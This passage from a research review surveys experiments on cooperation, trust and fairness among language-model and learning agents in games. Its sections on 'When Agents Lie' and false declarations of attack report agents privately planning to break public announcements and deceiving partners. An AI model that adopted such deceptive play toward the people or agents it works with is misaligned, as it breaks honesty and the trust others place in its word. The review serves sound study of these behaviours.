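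The model's best response is to contribute nothing if its partners always give 0, because the group cannot reach the target, or if they always give 4, because the group reaches it without the model's help. If its partners give 2, the group reaches the target only if the model contributes 20 units, so the model should contribute nothing when the risk is below 0.5 and exactly 20 when it is above.

The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, each time by contributing 20 units. Twenty was an optimal total in 300 of the games, so the models did fairly well where their usual contribution happened to be correct. In the other 700, the only optimal choice was to contribute nothing, and no model did so in any of them.

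That count is harsh because a model needs a few rounds to find out how its partners play, so contributions after the outcome is settled are a fairer test. If the partners always give 4, the pool reaches 120 by the end of round 6 even if the model gives nothing. If they always give 0, the target is out of reach after round 6 unless the model has given 4 in every round, because the six players could add at most 96 units in the last four rounds.

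| Model | Total, partners give 0 | Total, partners give 2 | Total, partners give 4 | After settlement, partners give 0 | After settlement, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

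Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing almost completely once the outcome was settled, so they do adapt within a game, and the paper's title is too strong for these three. Qwen and Grok kept contributing. Arithmetic errors may explain some of this, since each player had to add up the pool from the history, but Claude's and Gemini's results show that the prompt contained enough information to work out the total.

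The models hardly responded to risk. Across partners who gave 0, 2 or 4 units, partner type explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in total contributions for every model except Grok. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 per cent, whereas it would explain half for a player who always chose the best response. Grok's total depended mostly on its own first move, which it largely repeated for the rest of the game. It opened with 4 units in about half of its games.

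### How one missing payment sinks a group

Defaults that work in self-play can fail in mixed groups. If six players each give 2 units for nine rounds, the pool stands at 108 and needs 2 more from each player to reach 120. If one player then gives nothing and the others give 2, the pool reaches only 118. In mixed groups at exactly this point, Qwen gave nothing in 92 per cent of its decisions, and Gemini in 0.1 per cent.

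At a risk of 0.9, that missing payment cuts the expected payoff of each of the five fair-share players from 20 units to 2. The player who withheld it does slightly better than its partners, with an expected 2.2 units, but that is still almost 18 fewer than if it had paid the 2 units.

Groups of six Gemini players reached the target in all 60 games at the three risk levels used for this comparison. When one Qwen player replaced a Gemini player, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Five Claude players with one Qwen player succeeded in all 30, because Claude tends to give slightly more than its fair share, which makes up the shortfall. This extra contribution is wasted when all six players are Claude. Grok exceeds its fair share by much more than Claude does, and one Grok player was enough to bring five Qwen players to the target in 25 of 30 games.

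Of the 323 failed mixed groups that included a Qwen player, 298 would have reached the target of 120 if Qwen had given 2 units instead of nothing in the last round. This figure comes from recalculating the recorded games with all other moves held fixed. Across the games with the original prompt, Qwen skipped its last contribution equally often whether or not the group needed it, which suggests that the round number triggered the skip.

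Agents free-rode on partners who contributed too much. When playing with five Grok players, Claude gave 16.1 units, Gemini 14.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna 10.5. Claude and Gemini mostly kept giving until the pool was full, while Luna gave less from early in the game.

### Which model selection favours

Operators may change the make-up of a population by keeping or copying the agents that earn most. Huynh and colleagues estimated this effect without having any agents copy one another. They put the measured payoffs into the Fermi imitation rule and calculated how often each model would dominate in the long run.

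In a population of only six, selection favoured Qwen, which held 89 per cent of the long-run weight at a risk of 0.1, 66 per cent at 0.5 and 47 per cent at 0.9. Qwen tended to contribute slightly less than its partners, which is an advantage within a single group. This selection hurt the group. At a risk of 0.9, the selected populations would reach the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random.

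In a population of 30 that forms random groups of six, Gemini took almost all the weight at risks of 0.5 and 0.9. The measured payoffs at 0.9 show why. One Qwen player among five Geminis earned 9.52 units and the Geminis 9.16, so Qwen wins if these six are the whole population. But when there are 29 Geminis, only five share a group with the Qwen player at any time. The other 24 earn 20 units each, which raises the Gemini average to about 18.1, well above Qwen's 9.52. Gemini gained the advantage once the population reached seven agents at a risk of 0.9 and eight at 0.5. At 0.1, where missing the target carries little penalty, Qwen won in populations of both sizes.

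The winner also depends on which models are available. The small population favoured GPT-5.6 Luna when Qwen was excluded, and the large population favoured it at moderate and high risk when Gemini was excluded. All these results come from the original prompt, and Qwen's last-round behaviour changed considerably with the wording. The results are therefore better evidence for the effect of population size than for how well any particular model would do.

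### Group averages and individual players

A language model can resemble people in its average cooperation while following different rules. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested this by rerunning a large human experiment. Participants had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in one of two networks, either a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each or a network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. With each neighbour, a player earned 7 points if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise.

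Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues placed a language-model agent at each position. After every round, the agent saw its own choice and earnings and those of its neighbours. The researchers called the options green and brown to make the game harder to recognise, and falsely described the neighbours as human in the prompt. Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the lattice. The researchers chose Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average cooperation level was closest to the human average.

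Cooperation among Llama 4 players broadly followed the human pattern, declining early and then staying fairly stable. Llama 4 also reproduced the original experiment's main finding, that the two networks led to similar cooperation. Its averages were close to the human ones, but individual players usually varied much less than humans did. In the table, "reshuffled" means that players got new neighbours each round.

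| Network | Mean cooperation, people | Mean cooperation, Llama 4 | Standard deviation, people | Standard deviation, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network, fixed | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

The agreement in averages is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had picked the best match from nine models. They did not consider spread when choosing. Some people cooperated often and others hardly at all, while copies of one model mostly behaved alike. Giving the agents different sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's output is, did not widen the spread, and a second model, Qwen3 32B, had a similarly narrow spread. On the fixed uneven network, Llama 4 matched the human standard deviation,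 but simulated players who all tossed the same biased coin came closer to the full human distribution.

Llama 4 and people differed most in how they reacted to their neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated the probability that a player cooperates, given its own last move and the share of its neighbours who had just cooperated. In people, this probability changes roughly linearly with that share. In Llama 4, it often changed more steeply and was not consistently linear. On the fixed lattice, after Llama 4 had defected, its probability of cooperating changed in the opposite direction from people's as more neighbours cooperated.

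Since some participants in the original experiment may have played at random, the researchers also replaced 20 per cent of the agents with players who chose by coin toss. On the fixed lattice, the typical error in the probability of cooperating after a cooperative move fell from 0.40 to 0.26, but the slope after a defection stayed inverted.

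## Trust: promises, reports and reputation

An agent may cooperate because it expects its partners to do the same, or because it would have cooperated with anyone. Cooperation rates do not distinguish between these cases. Researchers therefore also try to measure trust directly, but each of their measures can change for reasons other than trust.

| Measure | What researchers record | What else can change it |
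|---|---|---|
| Money sent | The share of an endowment that an agent risks on a partner | Generosity |
| Checks skipped | How seldom an agent pays to verify a partner's work | General caution |
| Promises kept | Whether an action matches an earlier announcement | A change of plan |
| Reported score | The number an agent gives when asked | The definition of the scale |
| Inferred parameter | The weight on a partner's payoff that would explain a move | Altruism, or advice in the prompt |

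Whether an agent keeps its promises shows how trustworthy it is, rather than how much it trusts others. The same is true of how much money it returns in the trust game. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) focuses on the money returned because people usually delegate tasks to a language model and then depend on what it does.

### A trust parameter inferred from moves

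Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, inferred trust from the quantities that two Gemini Pro agents chose in a Cournot game, a standard model of competition between firms. Each agent chooses an output $x_i$, and every unit earns less as total output grows:

$$\pi_i = x_i\,(15 - x_1 - x_2).$$

If each agent maximises its own profit, each produces 5 and earns 25. If they maximise their joint profit, each produces 3.75 and earns about 28.1. Producing 3.75 is risky, because the other agent can then earn about 31.6 by producing 5.625.

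Yao and colleagues assume that an agent maximises its own profit plus θ times its partner's. Setting the derivative with respect to $x_i$ to zero gives

$$15 - 2x_i - x_j - \theta_i x_j = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_i = \frac{15 - 2x_i - x_j}{x_j}.$$

A selfish agent has a θ of 0, and an agent that values both profits equally has a θ of 1. Since the agents move simultaneously, the calculation uses the partner's most recent known output for $x_j$. The table shows the result for the agent that cut its output first.

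| Round | Agent 1's output | Partner's output used | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4.0 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.0 |

Agent 2 still produced 5.0 in round 2 and cut to 4.0 in round 3, after it saw agent 1's first cut. That move gives it a θ of 0.75. By round 5 both agents produced 3.75 and had a θ of 1.

θ is at best a loose measure of trust. Agent 1's θ rises from 0.50 to 0.875 between rounds 3 and 4 although its output does not change, so the whole increase comes from its partner reducing output. An altruistic agent that expected nothing in return would also have a high θ. Advice in the prompt may also affect how agents behave. In a related bidding game, Yao and colleagues told agents that low bids benefit everyone and advised them to match low bids and punish high ones. When they gave Cournot agents only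 the rules and the aim of maximising total profit, the agents changed their outputs very slowly.

Yao and colleagues then made the partner raise its output to 5.625 in round 6. Agent 1 responded with 5.0, slightly more than the 4.69 that would have maximised its profit, which they interpret as zero trust plus some punishment. When the partner cut its output to 2.5, agent 1 returned to 3.75. The researchers report a θ of 1 for this move, but their formula gives 2. In a ten-round game, θ fell to 0.6 in round 9 and 0 in round 10, so much of the earlier restraint depended on there being more rounds to play.

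### Trust shown by checking less

Chen's password game gives more direct evidence, because an agent that skips a check risks dying in the game. Three agents ran on the same model, and the fourth was scripted to be either always correct or wrong in chosen games. The table shows the average number of checks per game and the share aimed at the scripted teammate.

| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, reliable teammate | Checks, one failure in game 1 | Share aimed at teammate, no memory | Share after the failure |
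|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

The four larger models checked far less once they remembered a reliable teammate. One early failure removed this reduction completely for Gemini 3.1 Pro and partly for Opus and GPT-5.1, but did not change how often Sonnet checked. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the teammate that had failed, while the Claude models spread theirs across the team.

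The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. After failures in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the teammate, compared with 24 per cent after failures in games 1 and 5. The figures for Opus were 53 and 37 per cent. Chen suggests that agents keep a brief narrative from game to game, and that two failures in a row are more likely to turn it into "this teammate is unreliable". The samples are small, with five runs per model for the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failures.

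Heavy checking did not keep agents alive. A random agent dies in any round when nobody submits a password, and this rule caused 99 per cent of deaths among the Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, which checked the most.

### Announcements, actions and scores

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded both the agents' promises and their reported trust in the same experiment. They placed GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five for ten rounds and ran each combination of game and group 20 times.

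Each round has three stages. First, every agent writes a private plan that covers its intended action, its planned announcement and how it will react to the others. The agents then announce their actions publicly in a fixed order, and each one sees the earlier announcements before making its own. Finally, after seeing all the announcements, each agent chooses its real action. Announcements are not binding and do not directly change payoffs. After the round, every agent sees the actions and payoffs and scores every other agent from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through"). These scores go into the agent's next planning prompt.

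There are six games:

- In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 dollars' worth of enjoyment and costs 8, and the cheap one gives 5 and costs 2.
- In El Farol Bar, going out pays 10 if fewer than half the agents go and −5 otherwise. Staying at home pays 0.
- In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer earns 0 and everyone else earns 1. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5.
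- In the Tragedy of the Commons, each agent catches up to 5 fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15.
- In the public goods game, agents contribute up to 5 tokens each, and the program multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally.
- In Weakest Link, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. In self-play, Claude broke its announcements in none of its Weakest Link rounds but in 62 per cent of its Volunteer's Dilemma rounds. GPT's rates ranged from 15 to 97 per cent and Llama's from 10 to 99 per cent.

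The curves have four shapes. Some stay high throughout, some fall sharply after the first few rounds, some decline more gradually, and one rises.

| Shape | Model and game | Broken, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Payoff, round 1 | Payoff, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily high | GPT, Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| | Llama, El Farol Bar | 100% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
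| | Llama, public goods | 89% | 87% | 87% | 90% | 5.99 | 5.21 |
| Rapid fall | Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| | Claude, public goods | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| | GPT, public goods | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Gradual fall | Claude, Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% | 0.00 | 1.34 |
| | Llama, Weakest Link | 72% | 52% | 12% | 10% | 2.08 | 2.65 |
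| | GPT, Weakest Link | 57% | 19% | 15% | 11% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Rise | GPT, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% | −0.12 | −1.53 |

Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT learned to leave volunteering to others in the Volunteer's Dilemma. However, the average payoff fell as more groups ended up with no volunteer.

Reported trust often followed these curves. Claude's average trust score for its partners in the public goods game rose from 1.00 after the first round to 4.19 after the tenth. GPT's trust score in the Diner's Dilemma stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2.

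Agents sometimes became more honest without cooperating more. In the public goods game, both Claude and GPT groups became more honest, but only the Claude groups also became more generous. The average payoff in this game equals 5 plus half the average contribution, so contributions can be calculated from payoffs. Claude agents contributed nothing in the first two rounds and an average of about 2.1 of their 5 tokens in the last. GPT agents contributed about 1 token in round 2 and almost nothing by the end, and their groups became more honest mostly by being open about giving nothing.

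When agents broke their word, they had usually planned to. More than 96 per cent of the announcements that GPT and Llama broke in the Diner's Dilemma, and that Llama broke in El Farol Bar, already differed from the action in the agent's private plan. For GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the figure was only 4.5 per cent. These plans are weaker evidence of intent than they seem, because the prompt has separate items for the planned action and the planned announcement, which may suggest to a model that the two can differ. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action.

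### Broken announcements that harm nobody

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner enjoyment worth 5 dollars more and adds 6 dollars to the bill. The diner pays only 1.20 dollars of that increase, so switching leaves them 3.80 dollars better off whatever the others order, but it also costs each of the other four 1.20 dollars. Each diner earns 3 dollars if all order the cheap dish and 2 dollars if all order the expensive one.

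GPT and Llama agents broke their announcements about equally often in this game, but in opposite directions. GPT agents ordered the expensive dish every time, even after announcing the cheap one, and earned 2.00. Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which was better for the other players than what they had announced. They earned 2.99, almost the full cooperative payoff.

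The Llama agents nevertheless gave one another an average trust score of only 1.07. Claude agents also ordered the expensive dish almost every time and earned 2.00, yet their trust in one another rose from 1.00 to 2.92 as they began announcing their orders truthfully. The top score means reliable follow-through, so an agent can score well by announcing a selfish choice and then making it.

### Why payoff gaps in mixed groups persisted

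Shi and colleagues also placed a single agent among four agents that ran on a different model. The table shows average payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma when the single agent announced first.

| Single agent | Other four | Single agent's payoff | Others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
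| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |

A diner who orders the cheap dish while the other four order the expensive one loses 1.80, and the others earn 3.20 each. Llama's averages are consistent with it doing this in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT and 52 per cent with Claude. The gap was present in the first round, before any agent had a history to react to.

The gap persisted because neither side changed its behavior. GPT and Claude had no selfish reason to, since the expensive dish always gave them a higher payoff. Llama could have closed the gap by always ordering the expensive dish too, but it sometimes ordered the cheap one. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk, meaning statements that don't bind the speaker or directly affect payoffs. When Llama announced last, after seeing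 everyone else's announcements, it did even worse, earning 0.23 with GPT and −0.10 with Claude. This fits their explanation, because the extra announcements would mislead an agent that believed them.

Other results fit it less well. Five Llamas all announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which agents that took announcements at face value would not do. An inclination towards the cheap dish could explain part of the gap. Shi and colleagues also measured how often an agent's action matched another's announcement. Llama matched GPT's announcements slightly more often than GPT matched Llama's (52 against 43 per cent), but Llama matched Claude's less often than Claude matched Llama's (55 against 80 per cent).

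Llama's reported trust did not protect it. Its trust score for the four Claude agents rose from 2.08 in the early rounds to 3.27 in the late ones, although it earned far less than they did. It scored the GPT agents below 2 throughout but still sometimes ordered the cheap dish.

Adding a second Llama reversed the gap with GPT but not with Claude. Two Llamas among three GPT agents earned 2.85 more than the GPT agents did, while two among three Claude agents earned 2.70 less than the Claude agents did. Payoff gaps can also arise without exploitation. In El Farol Bar, a single Claude that announced last among four Llamas earned 8.55, while the Llamas earned 0.04 because they nearly always stayed at home. Claude's attendance did not reduce their payoffs. This gap is the largest in Shi and colleagues' data, although they call the gaps in this game minimal.

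### False declarations of attack

Lying also appeared in a longer game with conflict. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 20 agents on GPT-5 mini for up to 40 turns. Each agent built up industry and weapons, could attack its neighbours in a network, and drew on a shared biosphere. Everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere.

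In most runs, agents declared whom they would attack in the next turn, if anyone. Without permission to lie, 44 per cent of declarations did not match what the agent then did, compared with 65 per cent with permission. In most of these mismatches, the agent threatened an attack and did not carry it out, or attacked someone other than the named target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4 to 2 per cent of declarations.

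Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, but the game changes between a declaration and the next turn. An agent that cancels an attack because its target has rearmed may have meant what it said. The increase with permission is better evidence of deliberate deception, since changes in the game would not explain it.

Even unreliable declarations seemed to help the group survive. The biosphere ran out in 40 per cent of runs without declarations and 7 per cent of runs with them. However, attacks rose from 303 to 334 per run with declarations, and a smaller share of agents survived.

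When agents also saw how truthful each neighbour had been, the rate of false declarations barely changed, but broken promises of peace became even rarer. Seeing this record raised the share of the biosphere left at the end from 40 to 54 per cent when agents had no permission to lie, and from 46 to 61 per cent when they had it.

### Gossip as a source of reputation

Agents that never meet the same partner twice have to learn about one another from a shared record or from other agents. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested learning from other agents in a donor game. After each round, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The other agents saw the message but not the donor's action. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own long-term payoff, and the prompt described a game without a fixed end.

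| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

These figures are averages over five runs, and the lower ones varied widely between runs. Each agent had only four chances to donate, so its decisions depended more on the long future described in the prompt than on experience. When the prompt specified the last round, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, as backward induction predicts. Some of the other models still cooperated.

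Gossip also limited the damage from bad actors. Agents helped an agent that always defected less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than this pair because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

In theory, one bit of information about a donor's last action can be enough for indirect reciprocity. When Zhu and colleagues replaced messages with a 0 or a 1, cooperation fell sharply unless they also told the agents which digit meant good. Even then, several models cooperated less than with full messages. A sentence can include the reason for a judgement, which helps agents who share no rule for judging one another. This may be part of why gossip worked better in their study than bare records of past moves did in *CoopEval*,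 although the two studies used different games and models.

### Stated trust and actual choices

Mannekote and colleagues put a model's own forecasts into its prompt before it played a character in the trust game, aiming to bring the money it sent closer to those forecasts. The rank correlation between forecast and money sent rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma 2 27B.

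Each model also predicted how much its character would send over six rounds to a trustee who always returned 1, 3 or 5 dollars. The predictions generally became less accurate for later rounds, even though the models were told exactly how the trustee would behave.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, a more recent paper, has five parties negotiate 20 deals in a row. A deal needs four votes, and one party's secret goal is to make every negotiation fail. Each negotiation has at least one possible deal that meets the minimum demands of the other four, so they could always pass a deal without the saboteur.

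Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast soon identified the saboteur. In the main setting, which had two hard bargainers who held out for better terms, 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments gave the saboteur the lowest trust score by the fifth negotiation. The scores also affected votes, since agents accepted more proposals from parties they trusted. But simply showing agents their own scores did not significantly increase the number of deals.

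The researchers then gave Grok agents the same scores and instructions for using them in proposals and votes. This considerably raised the share of successful negotiations in groups with only one hard bargainer, whichever of three methods had produced the scores.

| How agents formed the scores | Deals, scores only | Deals, same scores with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Formula applied to good and bad conduct the agent reports | 35.5% | 66.0% |
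| Fixed list of five kinds of conduct | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Agent's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

The instructions alone had less effect. Grok agents reached a deal in 49 per cent of negotiations when every score was fixed at 0.5, and in 55.5 per cent when scores were random. In the groups with two hard bargainers, the gains from adding instructions to the same scores were too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini often identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok, but instructions had little effect on its results.

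The agents' private reasoning suggests why accurate scores were not enough. Some rejected an acceptable offer from a party they trusted because they hoped for a better offer later. Others assumed that the saboteur's rejection would block a deal, although the other four votes were enough to pass it.

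## Fairness: dividing money and sharing a resource

Agents that trust one another still have to decide who gets how much. A fair division can mean equal outcomes, where everyone ends up with the same amount; equal contributions, where everyone does the same share of the work; or a fair procedure, where everyone has a say and the same rules apply to all. A group can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, two agents in Cleanup might each get half the apples even though one of them did all the cleaning.

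Most experiments measure only outcomes, usually with the equality score. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* also measures how evenly agents share the work. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, comes closest to studying procedure, because the agents vote on their own laws.

### Learning to make fair offers

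In a repeated ultimatum game, even a selfish responder has a reason to refuse a low offer, because refusing may lead to a better offer in a later round.

Zheng and colleagues review an experiment in which two agents take turns as proposer and responder. The agents use Q-learning, the reward-estimating method described earlier for Gathering. The proposer can offer less than half, exactly half or more than half of the money, and the responder sets the minimum it will accept at one of the same three levels. The agents' only information is what both chose in the previous round.

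Learning has two phases. In the first, combinations that lead to rejected offers disappear because they earn nothing. In the second, the agents settle on either low offers that responders accept or equal splits. Equal splits become common when agents retain past experience and weight future rewards heavily. Responders also accept higher offers more often, as people do. About half of people reject offers below 20 per cent.

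A short calculation shows why patience matters. Suppose the roles are fixed, the proposer offers a share *l* below one half, and the responder expects that rejecting *k* offers in a row will raise the offer to one half for good. With a discount factor γ, holding out pays if

$$\gamma^{k}\,\frac{0.5}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; \frac{l}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \gamma^{k} \ge 2l .$$

If the offer is 30 per cent, γ must be at least 0.6 when one rejection is enough and at least 0.90 when it takes five.

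These agents care only about their own money, so their equal offers come from bargaining pressure and not from a preference for fairness. If the agents alternate roles, equal offers do not make their total earnings more equal either. Two agents that always offer and accept 30 per cent each earn 70 per cent in one round and 30 per cent in the next, an average of 50 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues also describe agents on a grid that raise, lower or keep their offer and the minimum they would accept. These agents made fairer offers than agents that copied successful neighbours, and fairness was again highest when agents valued both past experience and future rewards.

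### Split or Steal with language models

In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had language models play a simpler game for 15 rounds. In each round, both players speak, then secretly choose to split or steal. The payoffs are those of the standard prisoner's dilemma, where splitting is cooperating and stealing is defecting.

Four small open models each played 20 invented characters at two temperature settings, making 160 games in European Portuguese. Their partner was always GPT-4.1 mini, whose prompt described how to talk but gave no strategy. Both players split in about 74 per cent of the 2,400 rounds, one stole while the other split in fewer than 11 per cent, and both stole in the remaining rounds, roughly 15 per cent.

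The payoffs were equal in about nine rounds out of ten, but that figure includes the rounds in which both players stole and earned a third of what they could have had. Phi4 and Ministral 3 split in every round of most games. The two Gemma models were less predictable, and their play often resembled grim trigger or tit for tat. Characters written as trusting or dutiful split most reliably. The analytical characters exploited their partners most often, but there were only two of them.

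The high rate of splitting is weak evidence of fairness because the cooperative option was called "Split" and the Ministral agents often announced their decision at the end of their dialogue, before their partner had chosen. Leon and colleagues summarise whole games and do not show how the rate changed from round to round.

Split or Steal also has no offers to refuse, so it cannot show whether language models raise their offers or reject fewer of them with practice. One-shot ultimatum games can show what a model offers or refuses at first, but not how this changes with practice, and a responder who rejects an offer has no later round in which to benefit. The 20-deal negotiations described earlier did repeat bargaining, but their results cover whether a deal passed, not how evenly it divided the gains.

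### Fairness as a term in the reward

Researchers can also build a preference for fairness into an agent. Hughes and colleagues took a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt and used it to train agents in Cleanup and Harvest. An agent with reward $r_i$ has the utility

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i .$$

Here $B_i$ measures how far the agent is behind those who earn more, and $A_i$ how far it is ahead of those who earn less. Both are averages over the other *n* − 1 agents:

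$$B_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j > r_i} (r_j - r_i), \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j < r_i} (r_i - r_j).$$

Hughes and colleagues liken the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, if four agents earn 10, 10, 10 and 30, each poorer agent loses 5/3 × 20 = 33.3 and ends at −23.3. The richest loses 0.05/3 × 60 = 1 and ends at 29.

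Agents in a simulated world rarely eat apples at the same moment, so a comparison of their rewards at a single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t .$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that also controls how quickly older rewards fade.

In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-prone agents earned a high collective return, and two agents in each group consistently removed large amounts of waste. An agent that is ahead of the others can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning produces more apples for them. Most of the group had to be guilt-prone for this to work, since selfish agents could exploit the rest.

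In Harvest, envy worked better, and a single envious agent among five could be enough. The envious agent fined others that ate too much, which made overeating less rewarding. Each fine took 50 points from the target and 1 from the sender, so the group lost much of the value of its extra apples to fines. Envy did not help in Cleanup, where punishing a free-rider does not teach it to clean.

The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, so much of the effect comes from timing. A selfish agent has to learn that eating an apple now contributes to a bare orchard much later, whereas guilt and envy change its reward almost at once.

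### Combining fairness with altruism

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* adds altruism to the reward. The paper came out online in 2026 but carries the notice of a 2022 conference, so its comparison methods are older than the release date suggests. For two agents with positive returns, the utility is

$$u = \bigl(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\bigr)^{1/\rho}.$$

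Here α measures selfishness, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. At ρ = 1 the utility is an ordinary weighted sum, so an agent with α = 0.3 dividing 100 apples would give them all away. At ρ = 0.2, the value used in Cleanup, it would keep about 26, because the preference for equality stops an altruistic agent from sacrificing everything.

The table compares pairs of agents after training. The paper divides by *n* − 1 instead of the *n* in the usual Gini formula, so equality is 0 when one of the two agents has everything. "Shared reward" means each agent received the average of both agents' rewards.

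| Agents | Cleanup, reward per step | Cleanup, equality of reward | Cleanup, equality of work | Harvest, reward per step | Harvest, equality of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Shared reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

In Cleanup, inequity aversion nearly doubled equality compared with selfish agents but barely raised the collective return. Equality rose mainly because the free-rider left some apples for the other agent, while the amount of cleaning hardly changed. When altruism and fairness were combined, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. A shared reward increased the collective return, but one agent got almost all the apples because both agents received the same reward whoever ate them.

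Altruism and the preference for fairness had different effects when each was changed separately. More altruism increased the amount of cleaning. A stronger preference for fairness left the total amount of cleaning unchanged but spread both the work and the apples more evenly. With extreme altruism, the division of both became much less even.

The selfish pair in Harvest had the most equal outcome, with an equality score of 0.99, because both agents took apples at a similar rate, without restraint, until hardly any were left. Each Harvest method was run from only one random start, so the small differences in equality mean little.

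### GovSim and the shared fishery

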